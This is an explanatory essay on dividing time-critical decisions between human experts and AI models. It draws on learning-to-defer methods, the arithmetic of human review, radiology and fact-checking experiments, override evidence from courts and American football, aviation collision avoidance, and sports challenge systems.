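Here *x* is everything the program can observe about the case. *M(x)* is the expected loss if the model decides cases like this one, and *E(x)* is the expected loss if the expert decides. Loss is how much worse the result is than the best available choice would have given. *D(x)* is the added loss from the delay while the expert decides. All three must be in the same units, such as seconds of race time.

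Suppose a safety car comes out at a circuit for which the model has little data. In such cases, the model's choices lose 6 seconds on average, and the strategist's lose 3. Stopping now would save 10 seconds, but missing the pit entry would lose that saving. If consulting the strategist carries a 10 per cent chance of missing the entry, the delay adds an average loss of 1 second. The strategist's total is then 4 seconds, so the strategist should decide. If the car is closer to the entry and the chance is 50 per cent, the delay adds 5 seconds and the total rises to 8, so the model should decide, even though the strategist is better at the task.

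*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses a slightly different form, in which the cost of deferring is

*c = α × (1 if the expert is wrong, 0 if right) + β*

The number *α* sets how much an expert's mistake matters, and *β* is a fixed penalty for consulting the expert. In a race, most of that penalty would be for delay, and it would change with every metre the car travels. A team may also have several experts, such as a tyre engineer and a weather forecaster. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) gives each expert a separate penalty, so the program can pick the option with the lowest expected loss.

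The program has to learn these expected losses from past cases. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier, which produces the model's own answer, and a rejector, which selects who handles the case. Training them together lets the classifier concentrate on cases that the expert handles badly. The number of mistakes is a poor guide for training, because a small adjustment to the model usually doesn't change it. Mozannar and Sontag use a smoother measure instead, and prove that minimising it leads to the right rule given enough data.

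For each past case, the method needs the information available at the time, the right answer and the expert's decision. A version that counts delay also needs the time the expert took. Few organisations have all of this. The expert should have decided without seeing the model's recommendation, because otherwise the decisions partly reflect the model's judgment. The Copenhagen cardiac arrest trial collected such decisions by suppressing alerts at random, and hospital records later supplied the right answers. A racing team never sees how the other choice would have turned out, so it has to estimate losses in a simulator, and any mistake in the simulator carries over to the rule.

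*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites methods that address some of these gaps, including ways to handle missing expert decisions, adapt to conditions that change over time and control how many cases each expert receives. Workload matters because the basic rule considers one case at a time, so it could send 300 targets to reviewers who have time for 160. The growing queue would then make delay a bigger problem for all 300.

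The rule also cannot use information missing from *x*. If the program has no input for weather, it treats a race with rain at the far end of the circuit the same as any other, and it may keep the decision when the strategist knows better. Either someone has to enter the driver's report of rain as data, or the strategist needs a way to take over the decision.

### When a reviewer makes things worse

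Many organisations do something simpler and have a person review every recommendation. Whether this helps depends on how often the model is wrong and how well the reviewer can tell. For a choice between two options,

*error rate after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f*

where *e* is the model's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly rejects.

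Suppose the model errs in 10 per cent of cases, and the reviewer catches 40 per cent of those errors but wrongly rejects 5 per cent of correct answers. The uncaught errors make up 6 per cent of all cases, and the wrong rejections add another 4.5 per cent (5 per cent of the 90 per cent the model got right). The final error rate is 10.5 per cent, slightly higher than without review.

| Model's error rate | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Error rate after review |
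|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 5% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 40% | 2% | 7.8% |
| 2% | 40% | 2% | 3.2% |

In the second row, the reviewer rejects fewer correct answers, and review becomes worthwhile. In the third row, the same reviewer checks a better model, and review does harm again. Review lowers the error rate only if *c ÷ f* is greater than *(1 − e) ÷ e*. The reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one if the model is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and more than 49 times as likely if it is wrong 2 per cent of the time. An organisation that installs a better model but keeps its old review procedure may therefore lose part of the improvement.

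Counting all errors equally is often a mistake. In the first row, the reviewer prevents four wrong approvals per 100 cases and causes 4.5 wrong rejections. If a wrong approval means bombing a school and a wrong rejection means postponing a strike, the review is well worth having. In a pit-stop decision, the two errors are closer in severity, since a team can lose about as much by wrongly staying out as by wrongly stopping.

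The formula also overstates the benefit of review when a decision has more than two options, because it assumes that a reviewer who catches an error then picks the right action. A strategist may see that soft tyres are wrong and then choose hard ones when mediums were best. If only half the errors caught in the second row led to the right action, the final error rate would be 9.8 per cent instead of 7.8, and the review would have achieved almost nothing.

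A better arrangement is to review only the cases where the model is unsure. Suppose the model is confident in 80 of 100 cases and makes four mistakes in them, and is unsure in the other 20 and makes six. The reviewer from the first row, checking only the 20 unsure cases, would catch 2.4 errors and reject 0.7 correct answers, bringing the overall error rate down to 8.3 per cent. In the 80 confident cases, the same reviewer would catch 1.6 errors but reject 3.8 correct answers, a net increase of 2.2 errors. Skipping those cases avoids that increase and gives the reviewer five times as long for each unsure case.

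### Giving whole cases to one or the other

Two experiments have tested whether dividing cases in this way works better than showing everyone the model's prediction. In the earlier one, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*). The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimated probability of disease and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. They measured accuracy by agreement with the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

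The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions did influence them, since the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18 per cent. Seeing the predictions improved their accuracy when the AI gave a confident prediction that a patient did not have the condition and reduced it when the prediction was uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Seeing the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 per cent, so they could make good use of some extra information.

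Agarwal and colleagues traced the problem to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading (0.26 against 0.88, where 1 is full weight). They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. When the AI gave a middling probability, they tended to raise their estimates, whereas someone who allowed for the shared evidence would have lowered them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory around this second mistake. In the theory, the overlap between what the person and the AI know helps determine whether advice improves or worsens decisions.

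The researchers then worked out who should handle each case. They compared the AI alone, the radiologist alone and the radiologist with the AI's prediction, and chose whichever had the lowest value of

*m × V + C*

Here *m* is the dollar cost of a missed diagnosis, *V* is the expected loss from wrong decisions, measured in missed diagnoses, and *C* is the cost of the radiologist's time, which the paper puts at $10 a case. This is the deferral rule with a third option added.

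In calculations from the experiment's data, almost every case was assigned to the AI for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, if a missed diagnosis cost less than $100. When a miss was expensive enough, radiologists took part in 51 per cent of cases, and in most of those they did better without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would have been assigned to them with the AI's help. Nobody ran the resulting system on new patients, and the AI dates from 2019.

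The later experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), did test its solution. People recruited online judged whether factual statements were true, taking about 45 seconds per statement. OpenAI's GPT-4o language model supplied a probability, *x*, that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so that about 70 per cent of the statements given a probability of 0.7 were true.

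In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for every statement. The researchers used their answers to estimate *V(x)*, the chance that a person who sees the probability *x* answers correctly. The AI alone is right with probability *x* or *1 − x*, whichever is larger, so it should decide when that probability is higher than *V(x)*. This was the case when *x* was below 0.33 or above 0.69. At 0.5, where the AI could only guess, people were right 62 per cent of the time.

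The second stage tried several arrangements on new participants.

| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability for every statement | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

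Assigning each statement to either a person or the AI beat showing everyone the AI's prediction by 2.4 percentage points. Also showing people the AI's probability for the statements assigned to them added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. One reason is that an uncertain prediction gives people little useful information. When the prediction was confident, people spent up to 40 per cent less time on the statement but still did not follow the AI often enough.

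Both groups used the AI poorly, but for different reasons. The fact-checkers gave its predictions nearly the right weight but trusted their own information too much, while the radiologists mainly gave the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may trust outside advice but misjudge their own abilities. If so, a division of work that suits novices in an exercise may not suit the experts who later do the job.

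The study also suggests how quickly a division of work can become outdated. The researchers recalculated the best arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, which was right about 86 per cent of the time with access to the web. The share of statements that should go to people fell from 45.5 to 13.9 per cent. The accuracy gained by involving people, rather than leaving everything to the AI, fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. If people saw every prediction and made every decision, the predicted accuracy would be 83 per cent, below the AI's own. The calculation assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities exactly as they did to the old one's. Sol's true accuracy may be higher, because the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of 20 apparent errors that the researchers checked.

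### What carries over to decisions made in seconds

The method suits short deadlines because a program can compare a probability with a cut-off almost instantly, so nobody has to spend time working out who should decide. The mistake of counting shared evidence twice probably occurs here too, since a strategist and a model often use the same timing data.

The cut-offs do not carry over to a four-second decision, because the radiologists had no time limit and took about 2.8 minutes per patient. With only four seconds, people would probably be less accurate and the model should take more of the cases. To find out how many more, a team would have to test its own staff under its real deadline and include the time an expert needs to catch up. A strategist who has followed the whole race can take over a difficult call faster than one who sees only the cases the model hands over.

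Giving the model the cases it is confident about also works only if that confidence is justified. When Pitwall gave a car in 21st place an 89.1 per cent chance of winning, a simple confidence cut-off would have left that case to the model instead of sending it to the strategist. Agarwal and colleagues point out that designers can recalibrate a model when conditions shift slowly. But a sudden change halfway through a race leaves no time to recalibrate, and a racing team has far fewer past cases to calibrate with than the nearly 42,000 labelled statements in the fact-checking study.

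Both experiments also used separate cases with two possible answers and no opponent. A pit call, by contrast, uses up tyres that the team may need later, and a rival who works out the cut-off can exploit it. Still, comparing whether the expert or the model loses less is a better starting point than assuming the expert should see and approve everything.

### Deciding before the pressure starts

Experts can also do their part in advance, by setting the goals, limits and conditions for acting while they have time to think. A model or a junior colleague then applies them under pressure, as with the safety car window.

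Experts often contribute most by setting the goal. RSRL learned to maximise a score based largely on championship points, while Pitwall ranks options by how often the car beats its nearest rival. A team that needs only a safe finish to win the championship may want neither goal. If nobody changes the goal before the race, the model will recommend risks that the team has no reason to take. Experts can also set limits, which are simpler than goals, such as keeping one set of medium tyres for the last part of the race.

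A trigger point states when to act, and a team can calculate it in advance. In the earlier example, stopping behind the safety car saved 10 seconds if the track stayed dry and lost 12 if rain set in. If *r* is the probability of rain, stopping is worthwhile on average when

*10 × (1 − r) > 12 × r*

which means when *r* is below about 45 per cent. The strategist can therefore agree before the race that the car will stop if the forecaster's figure is under 45 per cent and stay out otherwise. When the safety car appears, a junior strategist needs only one number. The team can also try the rule on past races and simulations, which it cannot do with a judgment that someone will make on the spot.

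An ambulance service could do the same with cardiac arrest alerts by choosing the alert threshold that gives an acceptable number of unnecessary responses for each extra arrest recognised. In missile defence, commanders can specify in advance which kinds of object a system may fire at and where.

Rules agreed in advance work badly when something happens that nobody foresaw. Suppose the accident that brings out the safety car has also scattered debris across the pit entry. Under the rule, the driver should still stop, because the people who wrote it considered only rain. Someone has to notice that the rule no longer fits, think of an alternative and tell the driver, all within the few seconds the rule was supposed to save. Improvising was on Fitts's list of human strengths, but under this arrangement a junior colleague who may not know why the rule exists has to improvise when there is the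 least time. If the model also handles all the routine decisions, senior strategists get less of the practice that makes their intuition reliable.

A prepared decision can also go out of date without anyone acting on the change, as the American target record for Minab did. Writing down the assumption behind each rule would let the person applying it check whether that assumption still holds. Giving each rule an expiry time would force someone to review it. Mercedes' strategists similarly keep reworking their safety car plans for the next few laps.

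Planners also need a default for situations that no rule covers. The default can be to hold fire in a strike on a fixed target, and to send the ambulance when an emergency call is doubtful. A racing team has no safe default as its car approaches the pit entry, because staying out is also a choice and may be worse than pitting.

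## Who should have the last word when expert and model disagree?

The expert and the model can still disagree when the work has been divided in advance. The deferral rule picks who should handle a case before either has answered, but often both have already answered and their answers conflict. For example, the model may recommend stopping for tyres while the strategist wants to stay out, with the pit entry a few seconds away. An organisation can settle such conflicts in at least four ways.

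| Arrangement | What happens when they disagree | Where people use it |
|---|---|---|
| The expert may override | The expert's choice takes effect | Pit stops, American football |
| The model prevails | The model's instruction takes effect | Collision avoidance between aircraft |
| Either may veto | The action does not go ahead | Any action that needs both approvals |
| Limited appeal | A person's decision stands unless someone spends an appeal, and then the machine decides | Baseball, tennis |

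### The broken leg

The usual argument for letting the expert override the model is that the expert may have information the model lacks. In the standard example, from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday. An observer who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula, which has no term for broken legs because they are rare.

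But people also think they see broken legs when there are none. Suppose the formula is right on 90 of 100 Fridays, and a broken leg, or something equally decisive, explains five of its ten mistakes. An observer who overrides the formula only on those five days is right 95 times. If the observer also overrides it on 19 other Fridays, on hunches no better than chance, about 18 right predictions become wrong and one wrong prediction becomes right. The observer's score then falls to about 78, compared with the formula's 90.

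When there are two options and either mistake would be equally harmful, overriding the model helps only if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert overrides. The expert's accuracy across all cases does not show whether this is true.

### Whether overrides help in practice

Field data mostly suggest that people override models too often. Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied firms that gave job applicants a test, and found that managers who more often went against its recommendations hired workers who left sooner. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges, who decide whether a defendant goes home or to jail before trial. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and about 10 per cent did better. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, suggests that the better judges may be picking out the relevant signals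 from the other information they have, but warns that the sample included only 62 judges.

Such comparisons are hard to make because nobody can know whether a defendant the judge jailed would have returned to court. The researchers have to estimate this from similar defendants whom other judges released.

People also seem to misjudge when they know something useful. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied on an algorithm too much when their own insights were valuable and too little when they were not. But poor overrides don't justify abolishing overrides altogether. *Better Together?* (2025), which reports a randomised trial in child protection, acknowledges that people tend to override algorithms badly, yet concludes that an algorithm can improve decisions when workers do not simply follow it. The sensible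 response to the bail result is to find out which judges belong to the 10 per cent.

### Fourth down

Hiring and child protection decisions allow far more time than a pit call. American football is a closer comparison, because a coach has well under a minute to decide in front of a crowd. A team gets four attempts, called downs, to advance the ball ten yards. If the first three fall short, the coach can have the ball kicked away to the other end, try a kick at goal for three points, or "go for it" by using the fourth attempt to gain the remaining yards. If that attempt fails, the opponents get the ball where the play ended.

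The economist David Romer analysed 732 professional games from 1998 to 2000, and Scientific American reports that the data supported going for it far more often than coaches did. Coaches took little notice for years. *What was lost?*, a later analysis, reports no known evidence that Romer's work had changed their decisions.

Coaches have since become more willing to go for it on fourth down. In the first nine weeks of the 2021 season, the league's own model favoured going for it by at least two percentage points of win probability in 268 cases, and coaches did so in 147, or 55 per cent, which *Next Gen Stats Decision Guide* (2021) called a six-year high. The Los Angeles Rams' *Why Sean McVay has been more aggressive than ever on fourth downs* describes a sharper change at that club. From 2017 to 2024 the Rams went for it in under 30 per cent of the cases where another model favoured it by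 at least one percentage point, the lowest share in the league. In 2025 they did so in just under 60 per cent. Across the league, teams averaged a record 30.75 fourth-down attempts in 2025, against 16.72 ten years earlier, according to PFF's *Identifying the NFL's most and least aggressive teams on fourth down*. The season has grown from 16 games to 17, so the rise per game is about 73 per cent.

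Private information explains some of the remaining gap. Sports Info Solutions' *What Liam Coen Means When He Says It’s 100% A Go* gives the example of a quarterback's injury earlier in the game, which a model may not reflect. League rules restrict the technology that teams may use during play, so analysts can do little to correct the model on the spot. But such facts should sometimes favour going for it when the model favours kicking, and sometimes favour kicking when the model favours going for it. They can't easily explain why coaches leaned towards kicking for so long, or why they lean that way less now.

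Some overrides may not be mistakes. *Analytics, have some humility* (2023) refitted a fourth-down model many times on resampled data to see how stable its advice was. For one play, the model rated going for it 1.1 percentage points better than kicking, yet 44 per cent of the refitted versions rated the kick higher. The Rams' figures would count that play as one where the coach should have gone for it.

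Fear of blame is the other common explanation. Coaches are blamed more readily for a failed fourth-down attempt than for a routine kick, even if the kick contributes to a loss. The best evidence comes from college football. *Decision-making on the hot seat and the short list* (2018) used preseason information to predict which coaches would be fired or promoted. Coaches likelier to be fired attempted fewer fourth downs, and those likelier to be promoted attempted more. This fits a fear of blame, but the study measured job security rather than blame, and coaches at risk of being fired may also have weaker teams. *Updating Beliefs Based on Observed Performance* found that professional coaches react more strongly to an earlier failure in the same game than to an earlier success, which could reflect fear of blame or a bad way of learning from a few plays. Fear of blame probably explains part of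 the gap, but nobody has shown how much.

A coach whose decisions match the model's may not be relying on it. Dan Campbell's Detroit Lions made more fourth-down attempts than any other team from 2021 to 2025. Campbell said in October 2026 that the attempts rested on belief rather than a big study (Smith, 2026, *Dan Campbell*). The Seattle Seahawks made the fewest attempts, and PFF's model mostly agreed with their decisions.

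### Toto Wolff's case for the driver

Mercedes' team principal, Toto Wolff, argues for human judgment, but only partly because of the information humans have. In a video for WIRED, he called Formula 1 a data-driven sport but said that "data don't take decisions. Humans do." The team plays through 10,000 possible race scenarios, and then the driver reacts in a way nobody expected. Wolff thinks instinct helps in judging how a driver feels and whether a strategy is realistic from the driver's seat, and he describes the job as translating between the driver and the engineers.

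Wolff went further in a November 2026 interview with Yahoo Finance, reported in Scott's *Toto Wolff Backs Human Instinct Over Data* (2026): "I'm siding with the human because the human needs to drive the car." The driver also has to feel confident in the car, and Wolff would choose the set-up the driver prefers over one that is faster according to the data.

This is a good argument when the decision is about set-up. Suppose a simulation predicts that one set-up is 0.2 seconds a lap faster, but the driver distrusts it and loses 0.3 seconds by braking early. The other set-up would then give the faster lap. The simulation can predict the car's performance correctly and still get the lap time wrong, because the driver who overrides it also affects the lap time. The argument is weaker for pit stops. A driver can report worn tyres or rain, but cannot see the gaps between twenty cars, and needs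 no special confidence to turn into the pit lane. Scott concludes that no simulation outranks the driver at Mercedes, but Wolff's quoted remarks are only about how the car behaves and feels.

### Why pilots obey the machine

In aviation, the opposite holds for one narrow problem, avoiding mid-air collisions. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which works independently of the controllers on the ground. It checks the height and distance of nearby aircraft about once a second. If two aircraft are on course to meet, it first warns both crews and then, roughly 15 to 35 seconds before they would be closest, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The units on the two aircraft exchange signals to coordinate these instructions.

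The main reason for giving TCAS priority is that it coordinates its instructions to the two aircraft. An instruction to climb is safe only because the other aircraft is descending. A crew that obeys a controller instead may make the same manoeuvre as the other crew. The controller's radar picture is several seconds old, and the controller may not know that TCAS has given any instruction.

This happened over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on the night of 1 July 2002. A Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens, with the main telephone lines and part of the conflict-warning system out of service for maintenance. The controller noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Russian crew received a TCAS instruction to climb, and the cargo crew received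 one to descend. The cargo crew followed TCAS, but the Russian crew followed the controller, who repeated the order without knowing about the TCAS instruction to climb. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board, most of them children.

German accident investigators found that the international regulations on TCAS, and the manuals based on them, were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the Russian crew had no clear rule to break. A similar conflict of instructions had nearly caused a collision in Japan 17 months earlier. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, clarified that pilots must follow the TCAS instruction at once, even if it conflicts with a controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the TCAS instruction. Once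 a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller stops directing that aircraft until the conflict is over.

The rule keeps a crew from spending its few seconds comparing two orders. It suits TCAS because the task is narrow, the measurements are fresh and engineers have tested the logic heavily. A pilot may still refuse because of a decisive fact the system doesn't account for, such as that the aircraft would stall. A pit-stop model has a broader task, less current data and less thoroughly tested logic, and a team can ignore its advice without making the advice given to other teams wrong.

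### Letting either side stop the action

A third possibility is to act only if the expert and the model both approve. Suppose 90 of 100 proposed targets are legitimate and ten are not. The expert would approve 90 per cent of the legitimate targets and 40 per cent of the others, while the model would approve 95 per cent and 30 per cent. If their errors are unrelated, the results are as follows.

| Who must approve | Legitimate targets approved | Wrong targets approved |
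|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 81 | 4 |
| Model alone | 85.5 | 3 |
| Both | 77 | 1.2 |

Compared with the expert alone, the double veto prevents almost three wrong strikes but blocks four legitimate ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong strike does far more harm than a postponed one. The benefit disappears if the expert and the model rely on the same outdated record, as at Minab. Palantir's new checks in Maven would amount to a veto only if a commander could not override the warning.

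A veto also needs a safe default, an option that is safe to fall back on when a decision is blocked. Two aircraft on a collision course don't have one, and neither does a race car approaching the pit entry. If the expert and the model can each veto a pit stop, the car stays out whenever they disagree, which gives the last word to whichever one recommended staying out.

### Two challenges a team

Baseball introduced a fourth arrangement in 2026, in which players can challenge an umpire's call and a camera system gives the final ruling. When a batter does not swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through an imaginary zone above home plate, and a ball if it missed. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls send the batter to first base. The batter, catcher or pitcher may challenge the call by tapping the cap or helmet, but must do so at once and without help from the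 manager. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* has the mid-season figures, and KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* has the full-season figures.

| | Mid-season | Full season |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 4,452 | 10,557 |
| Successful, all players | 53.3% | 54% |
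| Catchers | 59.4% | 59% |
| Batters | 47.4% | 49% |
| Pitchers | 34.8% | 40% |

Catchers crouch behind the plate and have the best view. Pitchers are still moving when the ball arrives, and they made only 182 of the season's challenges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dodgers, Angels receive surprising report cards* (2026).

A high success rate is not the aim, though. Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026), in *Challenge or Pass?*, worked out when a challenge is worth the risk. Let *q* be the probability that the call was wrong, *G* the runs the team would expect to gain by correcting it, and *L* the runs it would expect to lose later by having one challenge fewer. A player should challenge if

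*q × G > (1 − q) × L*

which is the same as requiring *q* to be greater than *L ÷ (G + L)*.

Two calls from the first inning show how much the confidence a batter needs before challenging can vary. Starling Marte let a pitch pass with two runners on base, and the umpire called a third strike, which ended the inning. Correcting the call would have gained 0.782 runs and a failed challenge would have lost 0.090, so Marte needed to be only 10.3 per cent sure that the umpire was wrong. He did not challenge, although tracking data put the pitch outside the zone. The researchers estimate that a batter who saw the pitch exactly where the cameras placed it would have been about 39 per cent sure, which is less than even odds but almost four times what Marte needed. Nathaniel Lowe challenged the first pitch of a turn at bat with the bases empty, and won. A correction there was worth 0.032 runs and a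 failed challenge would have lost 0.085, so Lowe needed to be 72.6 per cent sure.

A saved challenge is worth less as the game goes on. At the start of a game, if correcting a call is worth 0.10 runs, a batter needs to be 47 per cent sure with two challenges left and 61 per cent sure with one. By the ninth inning, usually the last, there is little reason to save a challenge. Players behaved roughly this way, winning 61 per cent of their challenges in the first three innings and 40 per cent in the ninth.

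Players were still too cautious overall. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues tested their rule on 983 games played after they had finalized it. Under the rule, players would have made 6.14 challenges a game instead of 4.59. A smaller share would have succeeded (43.8 per cent instead of 54.7), but they would have recovered 0.536 runs a game instead of 0.452, or 18.5 per cent more. The gain is about one run every 12 games for both teams combined, and the calculation assumes that a corrected call would not have changed the pitches that followed.

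A manager who looks only at success rates could therefore penalise the wrong players. After a failed challenge in the play-offs, the Dodgers' manager, Dave Roberts, barred the outfielder Andy Pages from making any more. Pages had won 11 of 25 challenges in the regular season, and one more win would have put his success rate within about a percentage point of the average for batters.

### How the threat of review changes the first decision

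Appeals also affect the person who makes the original call. In 2006, professional tennis began letting players challenge line calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024; first circulated as *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*) compares officials' initial calls in 109 matches where players could not challenge them and 589 where they could. Hawk-Eye recorded the ball in both sets of matches, so the researchers could also judge the calls that nobody challenged.

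Officials began to call more close balls in. Among balls that landed out by less than 20 millimetres, the share they wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25 per cent. Among balls that landed in by less than 20 millimetres, the share they wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points. Accuracy on balls within 100 millimetres of the line rose by 1.1 points, which could be chance. There was therefore no sign that officials had become careless because a machine would catch their mistakes.

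Officials probably came to err towards calling balls in because that mistake is less awkward to have overturned. When a wrong "in" call is reversed, the other player usually just gets the point. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, so after the reversal the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, which invites a second argument in front of the crowd. Officials' calls also shifted after each public reversal, and shifted more when the reversed call had been "out".

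Fear of being overruled fits this pattern well, but Almog and colleagues say they cannot separate its effect from those of learning or pressure from supervisors. The tournaments with challenges also differed from those without. When the researchers kept only events observed both with and without challenges, the shift was about a third smaller and no longer statistically clear.

Baseball umpires' effective strike zone also moved towards the automated one in 2026, by more than earlier trends would predict. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports this finding from more than four million pitches since 2015. After a call was reversed, umpires adjusted their calls near that edge of the zone, but the effect did not reliably last until their next game. The threat of review may not be the only cause, because every umpire came under the system at once and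 the league redefined the zone in the same year. According to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*, Dave Roberts thinks that umpires "bear down" because nobody wants to be embarrassed.

An organisation that installs this kind of review should therefore ask which mistakes it exposes. If software flagged every cardiac arrest that a dispatcher missed but no ambulance sent unnecessarily, dispatchers would probably send more ambulances, which might be what the service wants. Almog and colleagues calculate that if both kinds of wrong call do equal harm and correcting them has no downside, the officials' response raises the value of review by about 32 per cent. If an uncorrected wrong "in" call does more than about four times the harm of a wrong "out" call, the response lowers it.

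### Conditions that favour each arrangement

Letting the expert override the model makes most sense where the expert often learns decisive facts before they reach the model and a mistaken override would do tolerable harm. Rain at a racing circuit is the clearest example. The organisation should briefly record the reason for each override at the time, because "driver reports rain" and "didn't feel right" may have very different success rates. It can then limit overrides to the people, or the reasons, with a good record.

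The model should have the last word only if it is right more often than the expert, people have tested it on the exact task, and hesitation is more dangerous than an occasional wrong instruction. The case for giving it priority is strongest when several people must coordinate their actions, as two flight crews must. Exceptions to the model's priority have to be few enough for people to remember under pressure.

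A double veto, which lets either the expert or the model block an action, suits irreversible actions when waiting is safe and the two draw on different evidence. Planned strikes on fixed targets can meet both conditions, but missile defence usually doesn't because waiting is dangerous.

A limited appeal works only where a machine can settle the question reliably within seconds and some errors can be allowed to stand. Cameras can settle whether a ball near a line was in or out, but nobody can establish in time whether a pit stop was the right choice. A team that has used both challenges must accept the next bad call, but an ambulance service could not refuse an override to a call-taker who has spotted a dying patient just because the day's limit had been reached.

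Experts can also be allowed to override the model in one direction only. An emergency service could let a call-taker raise the urgency the model assigns to a call, but require a clinician's agreement to lower it. The call-taker could then act at once on the sound of someone's breathing, and a mistaken hunch would usually send an ambulance unnecessarily rather than leave a patient without one.

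## What reduces over-reliance when there are only seconds to decide?

Being able to override a model helps only if people notice when it is wrong, and a deadline can make that harder. Explanations, second opinions from other models and rules that make people think first all take up seconds during the decision. Choosing which advice to show, working out how reliable it is and training people to expect errors happen mostly beforehand, when there is more time. Any remedy must also leave people willing to accept correct recommendations, because ignoring the model altogether would also prevent over-reliance.

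### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to let people check a model's reasoning and reject the recommendation if the reasoning is bad. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 online participants, who read short profiles and judged whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o were right about 70 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

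The explanations made no clear difference to accuracy. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, and much of the increase came on wrong predictions. That last result comes from an unplanned analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the accuracy result.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) looked at why explanations might backfire. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. The researchers counted how often people switched from a right answer to a wrong one. They also used a questionnaire to measure how transparent and competent the AI seemed to participants and how responsible they held it for the result.

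Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches (a coefficient of −0.255 in the statistical model). But people who found the AI more transparent also tended to trust it more (+0.211) and hold it more responsible (+0.217), and both were associated with more harmful switches. The three figures add up to +0.173, so overall, perceived transparency was associated with more over-reliance.

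The explanations themselves had a much smaller effect, because they raised perceived transparency only slightly (0.192). Multiplying the two figures gives about 0.03. Participants filled in the questionnaire after judging all the cars, so having just followed the AI may have led some to say they trusted it. The AI was right only half the time and participants got no feedback, which would have made it hard to learn when to trust it.

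Reading an explanation also takes time. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 95 people judged whether tutors had praised students effectively. They took six or seven seconds per item when they saw only the AI's verdict and 10 to 13 when they also saw its reasons, which a strategist with four seconds could not have finished reading. Written reasons increased over-reliance, reduced under-reliance and did not improve accuracy. None of these three experiments set a deadline, and Marusich and colleagues started their clock only after the whole explanation had appeared.

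Explanations can help if they are quick to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five earlier studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A strategist can quickly check "Stop now, because the car behind is 24 seconds back" if a separate screen shows the gap. Such an explanation wouldn't have helped Mercedes at Monaco in 2015 if the screen had shown the same wrong gap.

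### Advice from several models

Another remedy is to ask several models and treat disagreement as a warning. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested this with 348 people, who predicted someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a person would want a second date. Participants answered first and then saw advice from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was a decision tree, a simple model that sorts cases by a series of questions, and was right 70 per cent of the time.

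Using three AIs instead of one improved accuracy in two of the three tasks. In the income task, average accuracy rose from 70.6 to 73.7 per cent. Using five AIs gave no clear improvement over one in any task. The results on agreement among the AIs are more useful. The table shows what people in the three-AI condition did when most of the AIs disagreed with their first answer.

| Task | Switched to a right majority: unanimous, split | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: unanimous, split |
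|---|---|---|
| Income | 90%, 46% | 21%, 60% |
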